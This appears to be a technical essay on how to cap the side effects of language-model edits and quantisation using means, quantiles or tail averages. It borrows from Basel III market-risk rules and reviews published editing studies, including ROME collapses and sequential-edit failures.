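The EU has applied the other Basel III standards since 1 January 2025, but the European Commission postponed the market-risk rules by two years, to 1 January 2027. On 4 June 2026 it adopted temporary relief, including a multiplier that offsets increases in capital requirements. The relief should last three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects (MLex, *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission*, 2026). The European Banking Authority (2026) said in August that both were still examining it.

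Permanent changes to the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) may follow. In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted to keep a level playing field with the United States. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that possible changes to the attribution test and the default risk charge came up at a workshop in October. On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) added that dealers want the rules to recognise diversification between asset classes.

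In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) new market-risk rules take effect on 1 January 2027, with a transitional period for banks that use internal models. The PRA's draft guidance of July 2025 still refers to value-at-risk and stressed value-at-risk, which suggests these measures will remain in use for a while.

The older US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also relies on value-at-risk and requires banks to compare 250 days of trading losses with a 99% one-day figure. Wilkes reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (September 2026) that the new US rules give banks more incentive to use internal models than the British rules do. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026), the Commission expected in June that some major jurisdictions would start after 1 January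 2027 and considered their final rules uncertain.

*Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already under the new rules, had chosen the standardised approach, so neither sets its market-risk capital with its own expected-shortfall model. Other banks may do the same. A timeline by ICMA, a trade association for capital markets, cites a mid-2019 European Central Bank survey in which about 40% of the banks with internal models wanted to use them under the new rules and another 40% planned to switch to the standardised approach. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models.

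### Whether banks are safer as a result

In 2016 the Basel Committee expected the new rules to raise total market-risk capital requirements by about 22% for the median bank and by 40% on a weighted average. According to ICMA, the 2019 revision reduced the weighted-average increase to about 22%. These figures also reflect stress data, liquidity horizons and many other changes, so they don't isolate the effect of expected shortfall. They also don't show whether the capital would cover the losses in a crisis.

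The market turmoil at the start of the pandemic in 2020 could have tested the change, but the rules weren't yet in force, as *FRTB comes too late for Covid crisis* points out. Banks that choose the standardised approach can't provide much evidence on expected-shortfall models either. The case for the change therefore still depends mainly on the argument that a quantile doesn't reflect the size of extreme losses.

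### What carries over to model edits

That argument also applies to edits, because their damage can resemble an insurance seller's losses, which are usually negligible but in rare cases severe. In both cases, the person who chooses the position or edit benefits from a low risk score. The Basel Committee complained that value-at-risk had encouraged banks to take on tail risk, and that the rules relied too much on models that reflected each bank's "private view of risk". A developer who wants to release an edit often also chooses the test prompts. Like a bank supervisor, whoever approves the edit may see only a few summary figures, and will miss any severe damage that those figures leave out.

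Regulators' use of stress data is also relevant to model edits. Ordinary test prompts, like data from calm markets, may not reveal the damage. In experiments by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, harder prompts increased the average divergence after ROME edits about fivefold. A developer who tests edits only on ordinary prompts would probably gain more from adding harder ones than from changing the measure.

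Developers could also borrow the way bank regulators treat risks for which a bank has too little data. The Basel Committee requires a stress scenario for each such risk, and if the supervisor accepts none, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. For an edit, the equivalent is a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. Suppose Portuguese prompts make up 0.5% of actual use but are missing from the test set. Assuming a distance of 1 for these prompts would raise the mean by at most 0.005 but would raise the 99% tail average to at least 0.5. A developer with a strict tail-average cap would then have to test the edit in Portuguese before releasing it.

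The argument from coherence is harder to transfer to model edits because divergences, unlike financial losses, need not add up. If one desk loses 3 million euros and another loses 2 million, the bank loses 5 million. But suppose one edit changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50/50 to 60/40, and a second changes them to 70/30. Each step has a divergence of about 0.02 nats, yet the edited model is now 0.09 nats from the original. A third edit could restore the even split and bring the divergence back to zero. Subadditivity limits the expected shortfall of the summed divergences, but the actual divergence from the original model can be larger or smaller than that sum.

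A bank also uses expected shortfall to set how much capital it holds, whereas a developer uses the tail average to accept or reject an edit. If a bank underestimates its expected shortfall by 10%, it holds about 10% too little capital, and the multiplier of at least 1.5 leaves room for such errors. With a cap, a small error near the limit can turn a rejection into an approval. A developer could add a similar margin by requiring that 1.5 times the estimated tail average stay below the limit, but this would also reject more acceptable edits. Developers have no particular reason to use the 97.5% level, which the Committee chose to stay close to an existing requirement. They can instead base the level on the smallest group of prompts that needs protection.

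Finally, a bank can check its model against market results every day. A developer doesn't get this feedback automatically, because users don't see what the original model would have answered. But the developer can run a sample of real prompts through both models. If 1% of test prompts exceeded 0.02 nats, about 100 of 10,000 real prompts should too. A count of 150 would be five standard deviations too high, so the real prompts almost certainly differ from the test set. The developer can also measure the size of each excess and recalculate the tail average directly. Banks have far fewer results, and the Basel Committee accepts that standard backtesting can't directly validate models of default risk at the 99.9% level.

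## Whether the three measures rank real edits differently

In most published data, the mean and a high quantile put editing methods in the same order. They disagree mainly about methods that do no damage in most cases and a great deal in a few. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have edited the same language model under all three caps and compared the harm, so the evidence comes from papers that report more than an average, and few do. Huang and colleagues, for example, supplement the usual locality score with the KL divergence and with the overlap between the most likely tokens before and after an edit, but give one figure per method. The closest to a direct test is *FROC* (2025), which keeps the risk of unlearning within a budget. It combines insufficient forgetting and lost ability into one score and averages it over the evaluation set, so it controls only a mean.

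### Four editors after 3,000 edits

Jeong and colleagues made the same 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct with several editing methods and published percentiles of the damage for four of them. Each method produced one edited model, so the percentiles compare four models over many prompts.

Three of the editors fine-tune a single weight matrix. LocFT-BF raises the probability of the new answer, and OVERTONE adjusts the target for each token according to how well the model has already learned it. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens and in the model's predictions within the prompt. The fourth editor, UltraEdit, calculates its update in one step without training.

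The table shows two kinds of divergence, in nats. The "prompt" rows cover predictions within the text of edited, rephrased and unrelated prompts. The "answer" rows cover predictions of the answer to edited and rephrased prompts, leaving out the new answer's token so that the intended change doesn't count.

| Where | Editor | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | 99% quantile ÷ mean |
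|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | KLOD | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.513 | 5.2 |
| Prompt | OVERTONE | 2.379 | 2.225 | 3.776 | 4.312 | 5.366 | 2.3 |
| Prompt | LocFT-BF | 2.475 | 2.324 | 3.957 | 4.535 | 5.588 | 2.3 |
| Prompt | UltraEdit | 2.686 | 2.386 | 5.078 | 5.829 | 7.603 | 2.8 |
| Answer | KLOD | 0.364 | 0.168 | 0.808 | 1.342 | 3.119 | 8.6 |
| Answer | UltraEdit | 4.065 | 3.709 | 6.860 | 7.921 | 9.992 | 2.5 |
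| Answer | OVERTONE | 8.257 | 8.015 | 12.350 | 13.930 | 16.298 | 2.0 |
| Answer | LocFT-BF | 8.567 | 8.369 | 12.671 | 14.234 | 16.718 | 2.0 |

Within each group of four, the mean and every quantile rank the editors in the same order. This holds even for OVERTONE and LocFT-BF, whose means differ by only 4%. A developer choosing between these editors could therefore use the mean alone. The ranking depends more on where side effects are measured, since UltraEdit comes last within the prompt but second at the answer.

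Jeong and colleagues don't report tail averages, but the published figures limit them. In the worst 5% of cases, one fifth of the values are at or above the 99% quantile and the rest are at or above the 95% quantile. UltraEdit's 95% tail average at the answer is therefore at least 0.8 · 7.921 + 0.2 · 9.992, or 8.3 nats. For an upper limit, assume that all values outside the tail are as low as the quantiles allow, and put the rest of the total damage into the tail. For KLOD this gives

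(0.364 − 0.4 · 0.168 − 0.05 · 0.808) / 0.05 = 5.1 nats

So KLOD also has the lowest tail average at the answer. Within the prompt, the same calculation gives a tail average of at most 1.3 nats for KLOD and at least 4.5 for each of the others. The figures aren't enough to rank the other three by tail average, although nothing in their quantiles suggests a reversal.

The mean is much less useful for predicting how bad the tail is. KLOD is the gentlest editor, but its damage is the most skewed. For LocFT-BF, the 99% quantile is about twice the mean. The same ratio would give a quantile of 0.7 nats for KLOD's answers, but the actual figure is 3.1. Whether an editor meets a cap depends on the level of damage, not just on how the editors rank. KLOD would pass a mean cap of 0.5 nats on this measure but fail a 99% quantile cap of 1 nat.

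Part of the skew probably comes from combining edited prompts with rephrased ones. KLOD applies its penalties to the edited prompts during training and does not train on the rephrased ones. Its divergence at the answer, averaged over tokens, is 0.147 nats on the edited prompts and 0.579 on the rephrased ones. For LocFT-BF, which has no such penalties, the figures are 8.97 and 8.12.

Both measures in the table include prompts that the edits were meant to change, so neither isolates collateral damage. For answers to unrelated prompts, Jeong and colleagues give only averages over tokens: 1.1 nats for KLOD, 4.5 for UltraEdit, 9.7 for OVERTONE and 10.1 for LocFT-BF. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit's average was lower than KLOD's within unrelated prompts (0.19 nats against 0.26) but higher in the answers to them (3.0 against 1.5).

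### Knowledge-graph edits on which the measures disagree

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, studied a simpler kind of model, which stores facts such as "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist". It represents each person, place or thing by a vector and ranks all possible answers to a query by score. An edit should move a correct answer that ranks too low into the top ten. But if it does so by changing the vector for "chemist", "chemist" also rises in the rankings for other people and may push "physicist" out of Einstein's top ten. Lai and colleagues measured damage by counting how many known correct answers to queries with the same relation dropped out of the top ten.

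They sampled 1,000 facts for each model and made each edit separately from the same starting model. The damage distribution is therefore over edits, whereas KLOD's is over prompts. These are the four most damaging methods on a model called DistMult:

| Method | Successful edits | Mean displaced | 95% quantile | Maximum | Possible 95% tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | 100% | 14.9 | 101 | 295 | 105–284 |
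| Fine-tuning with replay | 37% | 18.2 | 188 | 308 | 190–308 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 47% | 21.1 | 197 | 308 | 199–308 |
| Gradient-based demotion | 13% | 21.9 | 78 | 2,631 | 193–435 |

Direct promotion moves the correct answer's vector just far enough to reach the top ten, while gradient-based demotion pushes competing answers down. Demotion is the worst of the four methods by the mean and the worst by far by the maximum, but the best by the 95% quantile. Only demotion would pass a cap of 100 on the quantile. Direct promotion and fine-tuning with replay would pass a cap of 20 on the mean, but demotion would fail it.

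Lai and colleagues don't report tail averages either, so the last column gives the range consistent with their figures. With 1,000 edits, the 95% tail average covers the worst 50. For demotion, one of these edits displaced 2,631 answers and the other 49 displaced at least 78 each, so the average is at least 129. All 1,000 edits together displaced 21,920 answers, so the average can't exceed 438. The range narrows further because 793 edits did no damage, which leaves only 157 damaging edits outside the worst 50. Each of those displaced between 1 and 78 answers, so the average for the worst 50 is between 193 and 435.

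By the same reasoning, the 95% tail average for naive fine-tuning is at least 199, and it can't exceed the maximum of 308. The two methods' ranges overlap, so either could have the higher tail average. The damage counts for the individual edits would show which is higher, and Lai and colleagues have put their code and evaluation files online.

The published figures are enough to rank demotion and naive fine-tuning by their 99% tail averages. Demotion's worst ten edits displaced an average of at least (2,631 + 9 · 78) / 10, or 333 answers, while naive fine-tuning's can't have displaced more than 308 on average. The 95% quantile and the 99% tail average therefore rank these two methods in opposite ways. On a second model, ComplEx, demotion again had the highest mean (24.2) and maximum (1,525), but its 95% quantile of 117 was well below naive fine-tuning's 183. The possible ranges for the two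 methods' tail averages on ComplEx overlap at both levels, so the published figures can't rank them by that measure.

Much of demotion's good quantile comes from edits that failed. Only 13% of its edits on DistMult reached the top ten, and a developer would discard the rest. Among the successful edits, the share without damage falls from 79% to 24%, the mean rises to 89 displaced answers and the 95% quantile rises to 203. Direct promotion, which always succeeds, has a mean of 15 and a 95% quantile of 101, so both measures now rank demotion as worse. Lai and colleagues give figures for successful edits for six methods, and on both models the mean and the 95% quantile rank all six in the same order, apart from ties. The six don't include the two fine-tuning methods, so these figures don't show whether the sharpest disagreement in the table would persist among successful edits.

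Discarding failed edits can also change which of two methods has the lower mean. One method penalises changes to other facts that have the same answer, and the other removes from the update the main directions that would disturb protected answers. Across all edits on DistMult, the first method displaced 3.4 answers on average and the second displaced 1.2. Among successful edits, the first averaged 0.6 and the second 1.4. A developer should therefore decide which edits to count before choosing a measure.

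The measures agreed when Lai and colleagues varied the strength of a single method. On a model called RESCAL, they relaxed the limit on the size of demotion's updates in steps from 0.01 to 1. From the tightest limit to the loosest, the mean rose from 4.8 displaced answers to 134, the 95% quantile from 9 to 1,003 and the maximum from 786 to 3,662. Disagreement seems more likely between methods that work in different ways. These models are much simpler than language models, so the results show that real edits can make the measures disagree, but not how often this happens in language models.

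### Compressed language models

Quantisation allows a comparison with far more data. It stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the whole model slightly rather than targeting a particular fact. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, gives detailed statistics for the tokens of a standard Wikipedia text. The table shows four compressed versions of Llama 3 8B, and the number in each name is roughly how many bits that version uses per weight. The last four columns show the change in the probability of the correct next token, in percentage points.

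| Version | Mean KL (nats) | Mean change | 1% quantile | 0.1% quantile | Worst token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 0.0014 | −0.019 | −3.7 | −6.6 | −24.3 |
| q6_K | 0.0055 | −0.007 | −6.8 | −16.6 | −68.5 |
| q4_K_M | 0.0313 | −0.596 | −19.6 | −56.1 | −98.7 |
| q2_K | 0.4451 | −9.123 | −87.2 | −98.9 | −99.97 |

q6_K clearly does more damage than q8_0. Its mean KL divergence is four times as high, and its worst token loses 68 points instead of 24. The mean change makes q6_K look slightly less damaging, though the difference is less than two standard errors and may be due to chance. As with CrispEdit's benchmark scores, the problem is that averaging signed changes lets gains on some tokens offset losses on others.

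The page has the same statistics for four versions of Llama 2 7B. Sorting all eight models by mean KL divergence gives exactly the same order as sorting them by the 1% quantile, the 0.1% quantile or the worst token. This is the strongest published support for using the mean in place of the tail. But rounding introduces small errors throughout the model, so using fewer bits probably increases small and large shifts together. A targeted edit, by contrast, can leave most prompts unaffected and damage a few badly.

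The mean doesn't show how large the extremes are. When llama.cpp contributors compared two 16-bit formats of Llama 3 8B, the mean divergence was 0.000025 nats. The 99% quantile was about nine times the mean, and the maximum was almost 500 times the mean.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, found across seven models that benchmark accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the mean divergence when the compression is light. This also supports the mean, but only to a limited extent, because benchmark accuracy is itself an average over questions and a rare, severe failure would barely change it.

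### Single edits that destroy a model

The collapses that Yang and colleagues counted after single ROME edits are a real counterpart to edit B, with edits in place of prompts. In GPT-J, they raised perplexity from 50 to more than 1,000, and in the worst case to 184,391. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so these increases correspond to 3.0 and 8.2 nats of additional loss. The three measures react very differently:

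- The collapses, 0.39% of all edits, add only 0.012 to 0.032 nats to the mean.
- They add 100 times as much to the 99% tail average, or 1.2 to 3.2 nats.
- They are too rare to affect the 99% quantile.

Ordinary edits barely changed perplexity. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, tested 1,000 random edits from the rest of CounterFact, and the worst raised GPT-J's perplexity from 49.0 to 50.8, an increase of 0.035 nats in the loss. A developer who looked only at the mean or the 99% quantile could easily have considered ROME safe.

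The locality score did not track perplexity. One edit to GPT-2-XL changed the maker of Motion from Apple to Microsoft and raised perplexity to 6,275, yet got a perfect locality score. Another edit moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters to Toronto and got the worst possible locality score, while perplexity stayed normal. Yang and colleagues point out that the score depends on a few simple test questions, which can't cover everything an edit might affect.

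The tiny denominators behind these collapses came from an inconsistency in ROME's code. The formula uses the same key twice in the denominator, but the code combined two versions of it, one averaged over several contexts and one from the subject alone. The two versions are usually similar, but in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J they differ greatly if the subject is the first token of the prompt. In GPT-J's collapse cases, the denominator averaged 0.04 instead of the usual 12.8. Llama2-7b avoids this because it adds a special token before the prompt. Its 21 collapses involved names ending in a full stop, and their cause remains unclear.

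After Yang and colleagues corrected the code to use the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity in GPT-J's collapse cases fell from 25,909 to 51.8. This correction would barely change the 99% quantile over edits but would lower the tail average by more than a nat. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls the same kind of sudden failure "disabling edits" and also provides corrected code.

After the repair, only 31% of the edits that used to destroy GPT-J succeeded, compared with more than 90% of ordinary edits. Putting random text before the prompt raised this to 100%, but only 33% of the edits carried over to rephrased prompts. Other editing methods can still ruin a model when a developer makes many edits in a row. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports this for several published configurations, at numbers of edits that researchers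 treat as routine.

A single extreme value can be large enough to determine the mean. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a single edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge. In one layer, the relative change averaged 339 across 4,096 directions, but one direction, with a value of 1.38 million, accounted for more than 99% of that average. These figures describe directions inside the model and don't measure damage to prompts, but they illustrate why the mean and the maximum can agree even when the damage is extremely concentrated.

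### Which facts cause and suffer large side effects

*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) found that the worst cases follow a pattern. A developer may therefore be able to find them without testing many prompts. The researchers invented two sets of facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on them until the models reproduced about 99% of the facts, and then edited the models with ROME. In one set, all entities had a similar number of connections, while in the other a few had very many, as famous people and large countries do in real life.

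With uneven connections, edits to well-connected subjects did much more damage than edits to less connected ones. The rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the accuracy lost after editing it was 0.82 to 0.94, depending on model size, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 with even connections. Edits that changed the subject's internal representation more also tended to do more damage, except in the largest model with uneven connections. A developer who tests an editing method on randomly chosen subjects may therefore underestimate the damage if the real edits mostly concern well-known ones.

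The edits mainly damaged other facts about the same subject. In the largest model trained on the uneven set, only 17% of these facts survived an edit, compared with 99.8% of facts that shared the relation but not the subject. Among facts about the edited subject, those with a relation similar to the edited one were more likely to change.

Two other studies also found that side effects were concentrated. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), edits changed the answers to unrelated prompts more when those prompts shared wording with the edit. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that unlearning mostly harms examples that the model represents similarly to the ones it should forget.

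Because of this concentration, how the measures compare depends on the test set. Suppose a developer scores each of 1,000 prompts as 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise, and the edit does as much damage as in the largest model of Takahashi and colleagues. If five prompts are about the edited subject and the rest are as robust as the facts that share only the edited fact's relation, about six answers change. The mean is then 0.006 and the 99% tail average is 0.6, but the 99% quantile is 0, so it misses the damage. If 50 prompts are about the subject, the same edit changes about 44 answers, and the quantile and the tail average are both 1.

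## Whether caps on single edits add up over many edits

A cap on each edit is of limited use if hundreds of permitted edits can still ruin the model together. Caps on KL divergence don't prevent this well, because edits that push the model in the same direction have a combined score higher than the sum of their separate scores. Total variation distance works better, because caps on its mean or tail average add up if the developer measures each edit against the model it was applied to. Quantile caps add up only if the guarantee covers fewer prompts with each edit. In experiments, damage often grows slowly for tens or hundreds of edits and then rises abruptly.

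### Why KL divergences don't add up

The mean divergence after a small change Δ to the weights is about ½ΔᵀGΔ, the approximation that CrispEdit uses. After n edits with changes Δ₁ to Δₙ, it is therefore about

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ΔᵢᵀGΔⱼ

The n terms with i = j are the divergences of the separate edits. The other n(n − 1) terms, the cross terms, measure how far each pair of edits pushes the model's predictions in the same direction. If all the edits are identical, every term is the same, and the total is n² times the divergence of one edit. If the edits push in unrelated directions, the cross terms are zero and the divergences add up, while opposite edits cancel out.

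Suppose the original model is evenly split between two tokens and each edit moves one percentage point from one to the other. One edit produces a divergence of 0.0002 nats from the original. Ten edits bring the split to 60 to 40, and the divergence to 0.02 nats, which is 100 times as much. To keep the total within 0.02 nats over 100 edits in the same direction, the developer would have to cap each one at 0.000002 nats.

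Even the square rule fails for large changes. Suppose one edit lowers a token's probability from 50% to 1%, and a second lowers it from 1% to one in ten billion. The first edit's divergence is 1.6 nats. The second's is only 0.17 nats, measured from the model just before it, because the token was already rare. But the final model's divergence from the original is 10.8 nats.

### Total variation distance adds up

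Let P₀ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and Pᵢ the distribution after i edits. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality:

TV(P₀, Pₙ) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁) + TV(P₁, P₂) + … + TV(Pₙ₋₁, Pₙ)

For any set of harmful responses, the total change in probability is the sum of the changes from each edit, and no edit can change that probability by more than its own distance.

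This holds on every prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts. It holds for the tail average too, because that measure is monotonic and subadditive. *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations* (2013) states the subadditivity for any number of losses. If each of 100 edits has a 99% tail average of at most 0.001, the tail average after all of them is at most 0.1. The probability of a harmful response has then risen by at most ten percentage points on average in any group with at least 1% of the prompts.

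The guarantee requires the developer to test every edit on the same population of prompts, excluding those that any of the edits is meant to change, and to compare each edited model with the one immediately before it. Many benchmarks instead apply each edit separately to the original model. Their scores can't be added up, since the same edit may do far more damage to a model that has already been edited.

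The sum can also greatly overstate the total change. If 100 small edits of equal size push in unrelated directions, together they move the model about ten times as far as one edit does. A developer who divides the limit by 100 is using a cap about ten times stricter than necessary.

### Quantile caps cover fewer prompts with each edit

If each of two edits keeps its side effect within a limit t on 99% of prompts, both do so on at least 98% of prompts, where their combined side effect is at most 2t. In general, if each of n edits stays within t on a share α of prompts, the total is guaranteed to be at most nt on a share of at least 1 − n(1 − α). For 100 edits at α = 99%, that share is zero, so the caps don't guarantee this limit for any prompt.

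No better general rule is possible. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) considers all the ways to split a loss among several parties who each measure risk by a quantile, and finds that the shares of outcomes their quantiles ignore add up. The table shows two ways 100 edits could spread their damage, measured as total variation distance.

| Damage from each edit | Measure | One edit | Sum of 100 | Actual total |
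|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on a different 1% of prompts each time | Mean | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 99% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | 99% tail average | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 on the same 1% every time, in the same direction | Mean | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| | 99% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 99% tail average | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the upper half, every edit passes a quantile cap of zero, yet together the edits damage every prompt. Their tail averages add up to 50, which is useless as a bound because the distance can't exceed 1. Still, each edit would have failed a strict tail-average cap. In the lower half, the sum of the tail averages is exactly right.

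A developer who uses a quantile cap can plan for the number of edits by making the cap on each one stricter. If each of 100 edits keeps the damage within t/100 on at least 99.99% of prompts, the total damage is within t on at least 99% of prompts. This requires much larger tests. To be 95% confident in all 100 results, the developer needs 99.95% confidence in each, which takes about 76,000 prompts per edit with none over the limit. The developer also has to fix the number of edits in advance, and the damage to the remaining 1% of prompts is still uncapped.

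A defender of quantile caps can also point out that the worst case may be rare. Emmer and colleagues cite a result for independent losses that share a distribution whose tail falls as a power of the loss. If that tail isn't too heavy, the quantile of the sum doesn't exceed the sum of the quantiles as the level approaches 100%. But this result is little help in judging a 99% cap. If each of 100 edits independently damages a random 0.5% of prompts, each edit's 99% quantile is zero, yet together they damage about 39% of prompts.

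Choosing a different level doesn't solve the problem in general. According to *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025), quantiles are subadditive at every level only if the losses always rise and fall together. For edits, this means that the order of the prompts from least to most damaged is the same under every edit. *VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) adds that if losses can't be negative and the quantile of their sum is strictly below the sum of their quantiles at one level, it must be above it at another. For example, the quantiles of edits D and E, which each damage eight different prompts, are subadditive at 99.5% but not at 99%. Real edits to different subjects probably resemble D and E, since Takahashi and colleagues found that an edit mainly damages other facts about its own subject.

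### Slow growth, then collapse

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, measured how repeated edits change the weights of Llama2-7B. They added up the updates to one weight matrix and calculated the sum's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. N identical edits would make this value N times as large. Ma and colleagues report these values for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute the updates:

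| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

Between 10 and 100 edits, the values for ROME and MEMIT grew much more slowly than the number of edits. MEMIT's value then rose fortyfold, so extrapolating from the first 100 edits would have badly underestimated the later value.

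General abilities can follow a similar pattern. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, were stable in the early rounds, but fell rapidly after the tenth and had almost completely collapsed by the end.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the sudden rise by a feedback loop. For a simplified version of the ROME update, they show that the size of the weight matrix changes according to

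‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + ( ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖² ) / ‖k‖²

where v_old and v_new are the values for the edited key k before and after the edit. In their measurements, larger weights led the editor to choose larger new values, which enlarged the weights further. The result is roughly exponential growth. Limits on the size of each update may not stop it. If a limit allows each edit to enlarge the weights by 1% of their current size, for example, 400 edits can enlarge them 54-fold. A cap on total variation distance can't compound in this way because its units stay the same.

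Liu and colleagues break the loop by rescaling each new value to a length measured on the original model. On Llama3-8B, this postponed the collapse of MEMIT from 400 edits to 1,500, and that of AlphaEdit from 4,000 to more than 21,000. But limiting the size of the weights didn't prevent side effects. After 20,877 edits, the model's score on neighbouring facts had fallen from 89.8 to 60.4.

A bound on the disturbance inside the model shows the same growth. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, study least-squares updates, the type that ROME and MEMIT use. Such an update has the form UVᵀ, and it changes the layer's output for an input z that should be unaffected by at most

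‖U‖ · ‖Vᵀz‖

The bound is small if the vectors in V are short or nearly perpendicular to z. In single edits to Llama2-7B, the vectors' average length was 2.8 for ROME and 23 for MEMIT. In a sequence of MEMIT edits, the average length grew far beyond 64, the typical length of a healthy model's activations. A stricter limit on each update slowed the growth but didn't stop it. The bound for a sequence of edits therefore isn't simply the first edit's bound multiplied by the number of edits.

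### When the order of edits matters

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of whether damage from single edits adds up. Their method, OVE-MA, stops a model from reproducing a memorised passage by changing what a few neurons write to its internal state. They applied the same 100 edits to OLMo-7B, an open model, in three different orders. They also tested an earlier method, REVS, which makes many more changes, each smaller.

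Hakimi and colleagues report perplexity, which the table converts into increases in average loss per token, in nats. The table compares these with 100 times the average increase from a single edit to the original model. The comparison is approximate because the edits measured one at a time may not have been the same 100.

| Method | 100 × single edit | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
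| OVE-MA, up to 5 changes per edit | 0.12 | 0.09 | 2.01 | 1.38 |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 changes per edit | 0.51 | 0.40 | 3.83 | 0.47 |
| REVS | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

For REVS, adding up the damage from single edits gives a cautious estimate of the total, whatever the order of the edits. For OVE-MA, this estimate is adequate for some orders but far too low for others, by a factor of 16 in the worst case. Perplexity also rose suddenly. With up to five changes per edit, it started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of 1.3 after 50 edits and 53 after 100.

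The single-edit figures measure the effect of each edit on the original model, so these results are consistent with the triangle inequality. If a sequence of edits moves the model's predictions a long way, the distances between successive models must add up to at least that much. A developer who tested each edit on the current model would therefore have seen larger shifts at some point in the sequence.

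### Methods that keep edits apart

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, taught three code-writing models about invented changes to Python functions, such as a new name or an extra argument. They then tested the models on unrelated problems that the unedited models could solve. These are the average shares that the models still solved within five attempts:

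| Method | After a single edit | After successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 89% | 89% |
| A-GRACE | 88% | 32% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 87% | 36% |
| MALMEN | 66% | 0% |
| PMET | 58% | 0% |
| ROME | 52% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 49% | 0% |

The three best methods were almost tied after single edits, so those scores didn't show which would hold up over many edits. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores each edit in an external memory, which intervenes only when the model's internal state is close to a stored key. Edits that rarely intervene on the same inputs have little chance to add up. But A-GRACE, which also uses an external memory and adds a network to help it recognise related prompts, failed completely on two of the three models.

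AlphaEdit is meant to keep edits from interfering by restricting them to directions that don't affect a sample of existing knowledge. If this worked perfectly, the damage to that knowledge would be zero after any number of edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection is approximate because it depends on a finite sample, and cites work showing that the resulting leakage accumulates.

Damage doesn't always keep growing with more edits. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested ROME on language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words. Locality fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, but was back up to about 73% after 100.

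The studies by Gu, Hakimi, Liu, Chhetri, Ma and their colleagues report average scores, pass rates or the sizes of vectors and matrices, but no high quantile or tail average of damage over prompts. It is therefore unknown whether a tail-average cap would have given earlier warning of a collapse than a mean cap. One result from Hakimi and colleagues suggests that it might. A single OVE-MA edit with up to five changes shifted predictions in random contexts by only 0.0004 nats on average, but in contexts that called for the tokens it suppressed, it made 19% of the model's correct predictions wrong.

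### Capping the total instead

A developer who still has the original model can compare the current model with it after each batch of edits and apply the cap to the total damage, rather than relying on adding up caps. This accounts for edits that reinforce or cancel each other, and it works for all three measures.

Testing the total change also requires far fewer prompts than testing each edit. For a 99% quantile cap, the usual 299 prompts are enough for the total, compared with 76,000 for each of 100 edits. For the tail average, about 3,000 prompts without any damage are enough to show that the final 99% tail average of the total variation distance is at most 0.1. Showing that each of 100 edits stays within 0.001 would take about 760,000 prompts per edit. Checks on single edits remain useful for finding out which edit caused a problem, but the guarantee doesn't have to depend on them alone.

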